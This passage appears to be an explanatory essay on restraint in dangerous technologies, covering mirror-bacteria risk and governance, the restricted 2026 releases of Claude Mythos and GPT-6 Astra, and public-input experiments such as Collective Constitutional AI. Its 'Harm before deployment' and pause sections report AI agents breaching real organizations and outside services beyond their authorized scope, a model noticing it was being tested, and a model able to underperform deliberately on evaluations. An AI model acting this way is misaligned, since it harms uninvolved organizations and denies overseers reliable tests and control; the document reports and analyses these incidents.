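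Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse everything at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect or fight a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. If it could do this, mirror bacteria would be much closer to a black ball than the atomic bomb or recombinant DNA were, because a single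 escape might cause the catastrophe. In Bostrom's terms, an accidental release would be a Type-0 disaster and a deliberate one would be Type-1.

Biologists could design the bacteria to survive only in a laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and someone else could later make the bacteria without it. New drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. The main benefit would be a cheap source of mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make such molecules without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

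### How the researchers changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. The foundation then funded a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts it at $3 million. Chemists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but Glass says no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting.

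Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life, and over dinner in February 2022 he explained why to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked. Zimmer (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists.

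Through late 2023 and early 2024 the group treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he saw that the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader, depend on handedness. Glass said he felt ill when he realized where 20 years of his work might lead.

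The final group worked in nine countries. According to Think Global Health, it included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The group included George Church, who had taken part in the early recombinant DNA research.

Adamala had won a grant to work toward making a mirror organism, the goal she now opposed, so her change of mind is better evidence than a warning from someone with nothing to lose. But the 38 signatories worked through the same evidence together, and a foundation already concerned about catastrophes had supported the early work, so their signatures are not 38 independent estimates. Those who had hoped to make a mirror organism also gave up fairly little. They abandoned one distant goal but could stay in their field, since Adamala and colleagues asked for no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for medicine and wanted most work on synthetic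 cells to continue.

### The choice to publish

In Bostrom's story, Szilard could not explain the danger without giving away the secret. The mirror-life group had an easier choice, because the idea had been in print for decades and governments had paid for the early steps. Silence would mainly have kept other researchers from hearing about the danger. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report that accompanied the *Science* article warned that well-intentioned research would probably produce mirror life by default if nobody raised serious concerns. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* also argued that people could avoid the threat only if they all knew about it.

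Esvelt thinks mirror organisms could become a weapon, and publication also informed anyone who might want one. The 299-page technical report covered feasibility as well as risks. A vaguer warning would have revealed less, but outside immunologists could not have checked it. The risk of publishing was easier to accept because no reader could have built the organism in 2024, and doing so was expected to take a decade or more.

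The group told governments before it told the public. Relman briefed officials at the White House and the National Security Agency, and others briefed the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. The group reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said. ZME Science reports that the biosecurity expert Filippa Lentzos called the approach "a role model of responsible science". Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that he doubted the value of raising an alarm so early (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

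### Statements, funding decisions and a government policy

Some of the researchers co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that has arranged or supported many of the later meetings. It held a symposium in June 2025, according to AMR.Solutions (2025), and it asked the US National Academies to hold the workshop that led to their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Another meeting was due at the National University of Singapore in autumn 2026. *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could make a mirror organism.

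Ireland and Ornes describe several other responses, most of them voluntary:

| Who acted | What they did | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other American funders | Refused to fund research aimed at creating mirror life | People who want their money |
| UKRI, Britain's public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Nobody is barred from the research |
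| Signatories at a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology | Declared that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks | Nobody |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |

The strictest step came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous research on biological agents, and a footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the first kind. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), who writes about risky virology, called the footnote "excellent" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

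Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy works through government funding. Universities that receive federal funds must also report similar research paid for with other money, but the policy only encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt equivalent checks. According to another footnote, stopping such research everywhere in the United States would require further legislation. Agencies had until at least mid-November to issue detailed guidance.

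No government had passed a law against creating mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy. The report quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight of dangerous pathogens. He thought the policy as a whole might prove too loose or too strict in practice.

### How certain is the danger?

Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". Nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one, so they argue from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria and individual mirror molecules.

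Ellington expects that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly with normal bacteria and not survive well. He puts it at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Other critics point out that certain cell-surface sugars already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that immune systems recognize both. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a scientist named Perrin complained that the warning had said too little about how the immune system might respond and how many drugs doctors could try.

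Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organization, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence on immunity is less settled, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, wants laboratories to study the question. They could test how immune systems react to mirror molecules without making living mirror bacteria, and the results might show that the warning was exaggerated.

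Even a fairly small chance of catastrophe is a good reason not to create mirror bacteria, because the known benefits are small and chemists can get most of them in other ways. The same reasoning does not automatically apply to every technique that might one day help create them, and scientists disagree more seriously about those techniques.

### Where to draw the line

The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) distinguishes mirror molecules, which it does not consider a focus of concern, from mirror organisms that can reproduce. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, which falls between the two. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that make proteins. A mirror ribosome would not be alive, and it could make mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than present methods, but building one would also be a step toward making a mirror organism.

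Adamala would stop research before anyone builds a mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks the ribosome is worth developing. He says that a mirror organism lies "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. Fady would prefer that nobody make mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if researchers never put them into a cell.

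A rule against *trying* to create mirror life allows useful research, but it depends on what scientists say they intend. Two laboratories could build the same mirror ribosome, one to make drugs and the other as a step towards a mirror organism. A ban on the ribosome itself would be easier to check, but it would also stop work that might never have led to anything dangerous. Fady therefore wants to begin with the narrow rule, which he considers uncontroversial, and was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even that by early 2026.

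In addition to the narrow rule, Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent the production of certain key components and to consider monitoring purchases of some materials, so that anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would face several expensive obstacles. The American footnote mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, so it is unclear whether it covers a mirror ribosome.

### Who had a say

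The *Science* article called for a discussion that included civil society and the public, but scientists had settled its main recommendation before that discussion began. They had consulted mostly other experts, funders and government officials. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist and co-author, told AAI that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed", which is a much more demanding standard than consultation.

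The later meetings reached more people. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) discusses public dialogue as well as regulation, and describes a workshop attended by more than 125 people. The workshop's programme, published by CSPO, the Arizona State University centre involved, included audience polls and a session on alternative perspectives. According to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), the Dialogues Fund has supported a forum of national ethics councils and planned a meeting with Africa's science academies. These bodies bring in people from different countries and professions, but their members are still mostly specialists. UNESCO's bioethics committee also relied on experts for its wider study of synthetic biology, and heard them in private online sessions (UNESCO, 2024).

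The Dialogues Fund, which was founded to address the danger of mirror bacteria, helped pay for the Arizona State workshop where people debated that danger. This gave the fund some influence over which questions people discussed, but it does not show that the debate was unfair, since critics had a place on the programme.

The wider public seems to have changed few decisions, if any. The American policy carried out a 2025 presidential order on dangerous biological research, and Congress did not vote on the new ban. A public vote on the organism itself might well have produced the same answer, since hardly anyone would lose by forgoing it. The mirror ribosome is a better subject for a citizens' assembly, because patients might gain from cheaper drugs while everyone would share the added risk. WHO notes that mirror bacteria could do disproportionate harm in low- and middle-income countries, so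 residents of those countries have a particular claim to take part. Assembly members could weigh these interests without learning how to make the ribosome or the bacteria.

### Why restraint was easier than with AI

The long lead time gave people time to act before anyone had built a mirror organism and had a stake in defending it. Think Global Health gives a range of 10 to 30 years from the warning. Michael Kay, a co-author who had also hoped to make mirror life, said through University of Utah Health that even the simplest mirror bacterium was far too complex to attempt. Church, however, said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work. The participants in the 2019 meeting had also underestimated how fast the relevant techniques were advancing, so the 10-to-30-year estimate deserves some caution.

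*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts this opportunity with the case of nuclear weapons, which governments began trying to control in 1946, after the United States had used them. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, since companies have already built powerful models and are using them to develop new ones. Sana Zakaria, who studies emerging technology at the research organization RAND Europe, told Ireland that governance of AI was already "playing catch-up".

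No company had built a business on mirror bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author, explained in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that chemical synthesis had removed the industrial reason for making them, leaving mainly the scientific challenge. An AI company, by contrast, would give up its main product if it stopped developing stronger models. This lack of commercial interest in mirror bacteria could still end if mirror ribosomes became valuable. Glass can imagine a future drug company promising to keep a mirror organism safely contained and asking the public to trust it.

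No state was openly racing to create mirror life either, and BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be working towards it. But the United States, China and the European Union had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. A secret programme would also be hard to rule out, and RAND has studied scenarios in which international tension leads a country to pursue a new biological weapon. However, a mirror bacterium that spread worldwide would threaten the country that made it as much as its enemies. A government that expects a more powerful AI system to give it a military or economic advantage has a much stronger reason to keep going when others stop.

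## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, 2026

In 2026 two American companies built AI models that they considered dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organizations. OpenAI warned about a model called Astra on 7 August and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. No American law required either company to ask permission before releasing its model.

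### Who got Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, like those Anthropic already sold, and not one designed for hacking. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted to give the software industry time to fix them before others could find them the same way.

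Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a plan to give defenders a head start. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organizations also got access, at Anthropic's expense.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it judged that general release would be too risky. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains written safety thresholds, did not require this, according to the model's system card, a 244-page document about its abilities and tests. The company was therefore free to change its mind.

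The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, checked some of the claims with its own tests, and the partners could see for themselves what the model found in their software. Everyone else had to rely on the system card.

Anthropic also decided whose software would get attention first. It had good reason to start with large technology companies, since fixing a common operating system protects everyone who installs the fix. But a hospital that depends on obscure or outdated software gained much less and had no way to argue for inclusion.

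### The American government steps in

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on vetting advanced models. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

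Ten days later the government stopped a release anyway. The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. MeriTalk reports that the government let some organizations use Mythos 5 again on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

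The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies took part in the preview. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it sent names to the government and received feedback. When the restrictions ended in July, a White House official denied that the government had approved the wider release, saying that OpenAI did not need approval (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

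So officials could delay or interrupt a release, but they had no settled standard for doing so. The companies negotiated with them in private, and the public learned the outcome from announcements and leaks. A government's ability to act within days is useful in an emergency, but it can also act for poor reasons. Nobody outside the negotiations could judge whether the danger from Fable 5 had fallen between 12 and 30 June.

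### Astra's 27 days from warning to release

OpenAI did have a written threshold for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, a model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
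- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A model at the lower level, High, can develop some exploits of this kind or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI had treated its models as High since February.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to let government agencies and some safety organizations test the model. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI released the model two days later.

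The rating relied partly on tests by OpenAI's own security experts. They asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

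Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system are also hardly "many" critical systems. OpenAI could probably have defended a High rating, and it deserves some credit for choosing the rating that required stronger safeguards.

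OpenAI released the model despite its Critical rating. Its framework allows this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were good enough. They had a confidential report with details that might help attackers, while the public got a summary.

Several outside groups tested Astra beforehand, but none could veto the release. Four private organizations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days to test the model. The AI Security Institute ran out of time for some of its tests of whether people could reliably monitor the model.

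Astra went first to organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI planned to bring it to ChatGPT and to software developers within days. Ordinary users got a more restricted version. In one set of tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write an exploit demonstrating a flaw, compared with 92 per cent when it had the permissions OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. OpenAI thus released Astra while trying to withhold its most dangerous skills, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public altogether.

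### What the hacking tests measured

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

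This shows that a model can link many separate skills over a long task without human guidance. With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, but it had shown that small, poorly defended organizations were at risk.

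The same skills are useful for defence. A company can use a model to search its own software for flaws before release, and the model can often write the fixes too. After the browser and operating system tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the companies that maintain the software. OpenAI also offered Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits.

A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study a published patch to learn what it repairs. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Defenders gain in the long run if they can patch these vulnerabilities, but attackers with a similar model might gain more in the first months.

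### The evidence on biological weapons

Cyberattacks can do enormous damage, but biological weapons fit the idea of a black ball much better, because one release could kill people all over the world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in 2026, provides the most direct evidence on whether AI helps amateurs in a laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone tried a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

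The participants with AI did no better than those without it, even though the models could answer difficult questions about virology. This is reassuring, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could be chance.

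The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists and no direct evidence about Mythos 5 or Astra. No one has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

For newer models, the companies rely mainly on written tests and expert judgment. On one set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, 36 experts averaged 22 per cent, while Astra scored 56 per cent. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biology, meaning it might give novices meaningful help with known threats. OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or do all the work itself. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four of OpenAI's new tests for that level.

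Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its CB-1 threshold covers help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help for expert teams trying to make new ones, which could do far more harm than past catastrophes. In its June system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged it had not crossed CB-2.

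These findings are weaker evidence than they look. A model can explain why an experiment failed while a beginner who asks it for help still spills the sample, so high scores may overstate the danger. Scores may also understate the danger, since a model can refuse dangerous questions in a test and answer them after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI tries to correct for refusals by counting each one as a right answer, which raises Astra's score on one test from 63 to 90 per cent. The corrected score is therefore an upper limit. Each company also sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them.

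### Is current AI a black ball?

Mythos Preview and Astra are probably not black balls. Nothing in these tests suggests that either would destroy civilization by default. The worst cyber scenarios OpenAI planned for include attacks on critical infrastructure and a break-in at major financial institutions that causes billions of dollars in losses. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is far higher, at about 1.2 billion deaths or a lasting economic collapse. People would have to combine many successful attacks and prevent recovery to do that much harm through computers alone.

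In biology, the case that these models are safe depends on a small trial of older models and on the companies' own judgment. If a model let one ordinary person in a hundred make a pandemic pathogen, the situation would be close to Bostrom's easy-nukes case, because so many people use these systems. The trial does not suggest that the 2025 models could do this. For the 2026 models, outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the protection comes from safeguards and how much from the models' limited abilities.

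The safety of one model is also weak evidence that the next will be safe. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. Even if everyone agreed today that Astra is a gray ball, they would still have to examine its successors, and someone would need the authority to act on what they found.

### How much time restricted access buys

Anthropic expected its lead to be short. In April it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. The AI Security Institute has estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview on those tasks between early August and early November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027.

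These dates are rough. The gap measures performance on particular tests, and a developer can tune a model to do well on them without making it equally good at real attacks. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large step, so rivals might need longer than usual to catch up. But a thief who stole its trained parameters would not need to wait.

Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, Anthropic's list of partners and OpenAI's monitoring lose much of their value, because anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately and train away its refusals. Restricting access is still useful if defenders repair the most important software flaws in the months before then. It is less useful for biology, because vaccines and better ventilation usually take much longer than half a year to reach everyone.

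Four to seven months is also short for a public decision. The Cambridge review board needed more than four months to consider one kind of experiment at two universities. A national assembly that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview might have finished its report just as an open-weight rival appeared.

### Harm before deployment

In July 2026 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations, none of which had agreed to be a target, during tests going back to April. The damage was limited. It happened during testing, so a rule requiring public consent before deployment would not have prevented it.

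Companies also use their models before the public can. OpenAI says its employees had Astra for weeks before the launch. The company recognized the risk in August, when it extended its strictest security rules to Astra's training and internal use.

Testing is also becoming harder to trust. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. But in a different simulation, the AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Clearer instructions evidently help, but people will not always think of everything they need to forbid.

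Astra often suspected that the institute's simulation was not real, so it might behave differently outside one. In 41 per cent of Apollo Research's samples at one setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests when told to, and admitted that it would probably be unable to catch a model doing this reliably.

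Waiting until deployment to decide may therefore be too late, but deciding before training means guessing what the model will be able to do. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, with only a few months between the two stages. The Cambridge board suggests a partial answer. It set conditions for the laboratory before scientists did the experiments, without having to predict each result. A public body could similarly set security standards for the places where companies train and test powerful models, and send inspectors. This would address accidents during testing, but it would not settle whether society wants the finished model.

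### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge

Both companies slowed down after the incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first of the company's pauses and reports that the new security work caused great cost and delay. Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models did. Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

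| Company | What it stopped | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of the same kind of training | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests by outside groups, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
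| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |

The events in the last two rows followed new problems in September. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, an agent in training reached an outside service without permission. The Associated Press reported the wider pause and linked it to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government sites. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI was shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

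The pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and money for safety without a legal order. The September incident shows that OpenAI had resumed some work before its safeguards could prevent this kind of accident. Outsiders could not have corrected that judgment, because OpenAI alone decided what was safe enough to restart.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause the development of stronger models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

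Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It added that the tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements.

The first argument is reasonable but incomplete. A pause by Anthropic would not stop OpenAI, and the open-weight gap means it would not stop others for long. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will pause even when all of them would prefer to. Bostrom would call the resulting danger Type-2a. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down together, which would avoid this problem if the others kept to it.

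In April, six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though no rule, including its own policy, required it to. People outside the company had reason to welcome the decision, but without such a requirement they could not have counted on it.

### Should the companies decide?

The companies can act quickly. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming it and immediately changed its internal rules. A legislature could not have acted that fast, and a regulator would first have needed someone to tell it the test results.

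Companies also know the most about their models, because their engineers can examine internal workings and unfinished versions that outsiders rarely see. Companies can also keep details of software flaws secret until the software's makers have fixed them. If a public hearing had discussed Astra's results in full, attackers might have learned how to repeat them.

These are good arguments for letting companies act first in an emergency, but not for leaving the final decision to them. A company that can stop a test within an hour could still be required to get permission before selling the model. Government inspectors can see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details, so secrecy is not a decisive obstacle. The AI Security Institute already does something like this.

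The main argument against company discretion is that the company profits from release while other people bear much of the risk. OpenAI launched Astra while competing with Anthropic, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to regain the initiative. OpenAI's leaders therefore had a strong incentive to find the safeguards sufficient, though this does not prove that they judged them dishonestly. The outside testers had too little time to challenge the safeguards thoroughly.

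The second objection is the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic's caution in April could protect the public only as long as nobody else released a similar model without similar safeguards.

After the June export order, Anthropic itself said that the state should be able "to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent and fair process set by statute (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Such a process would need staff who understand the models, and they would need access before the company has set a launch date. OpenAI published its Critical rating only two days before releasing Astra, which left no time for anyone else to weigh the evidence.

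## Public input on AI models, 2023 to 2026

The public had no say in the release of Claude Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, although Anthropic and OpenAI had each already asked about a thousand people how AI models should behave. Other technology companies, Stanford University and several governments held similar exercises, with between 60 and about 1,500 participants. No sponsor is known to have promised beforehand to follow the results.

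Some organizers bought a sample from an online survey company. Others invited people at random and then drew a balanced group from those who accepted. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that some groups accept invitations more often than others, so a simple random draw from the volunteers would probably produce a panel that is older and better educated than the population. Organizers correct for this by allowing only panels that match the population on chosen characteristics and then drawing one of those by lot.

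### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The model writes pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle from a written list, the "constitution". Training then makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempt.

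A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company did not track race. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements about how a chatbot should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, which left 275 statements. They also removed some demands that a constitution could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Participants never talked to one another, and nobody measured whether they changed their minds, so the exercise was closer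 to an opinion poll than to deliberation.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used software that sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting records. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of group A that agreed by the share of group B that agreed:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95. A statement that both groups liked equally needed about 85 per cent support in each to pass. If 95 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B agreed with a statement, and group A made up about two-thirds of the participants, overall support would be 83 per cent, but the statement would score only 0.57 and fail.

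*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The formula protects a large group with its own voting pattern but does little for a small minority scattered across both groups. If 5 per cent of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily.

The researchers then trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

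The models were about equally good at mathematics and at answering questions on academic subjects. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out necessary information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless. The difference was barely statistically significant, equivalent to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

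Some differences in the models' behaviour matched differences between their constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But the public model refused to answer ordinary political questions more often, probably because its constitution stressed impartiality.

These examples do not show how closely the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had investigated whether such a model follows a particular principle. The lower bias scores are encouraging, but they measure only a small part of what participants asked for.

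The public model remained a research project, but Anthropic used one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to train models it released.

Researchers have also used the public constitution to test other models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), they trained small models on people's ratings of AI answers. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models by how well their answers fitted the constitution's 75 clauses. A model trained only on ratings from a panel that mirrored American adults ranked above one trained on all the ratings. This suggests that the choice of participants affects the result, although the ranking relied on an AI system's judgment.

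### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 survey

In May 2023 OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme offering ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI suggested questions such as how a chatbot should treat disputed opinions and when it should criticize public figures. It said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

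Each of the ten teams recruited its own participants and designed its own procedure, so the programme had no single sample or result. In January 2024, OpenAI reported that several teams had found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. The teams had also struggled to reach people with poor internet access. OpenAI set up a small team to continue the research.

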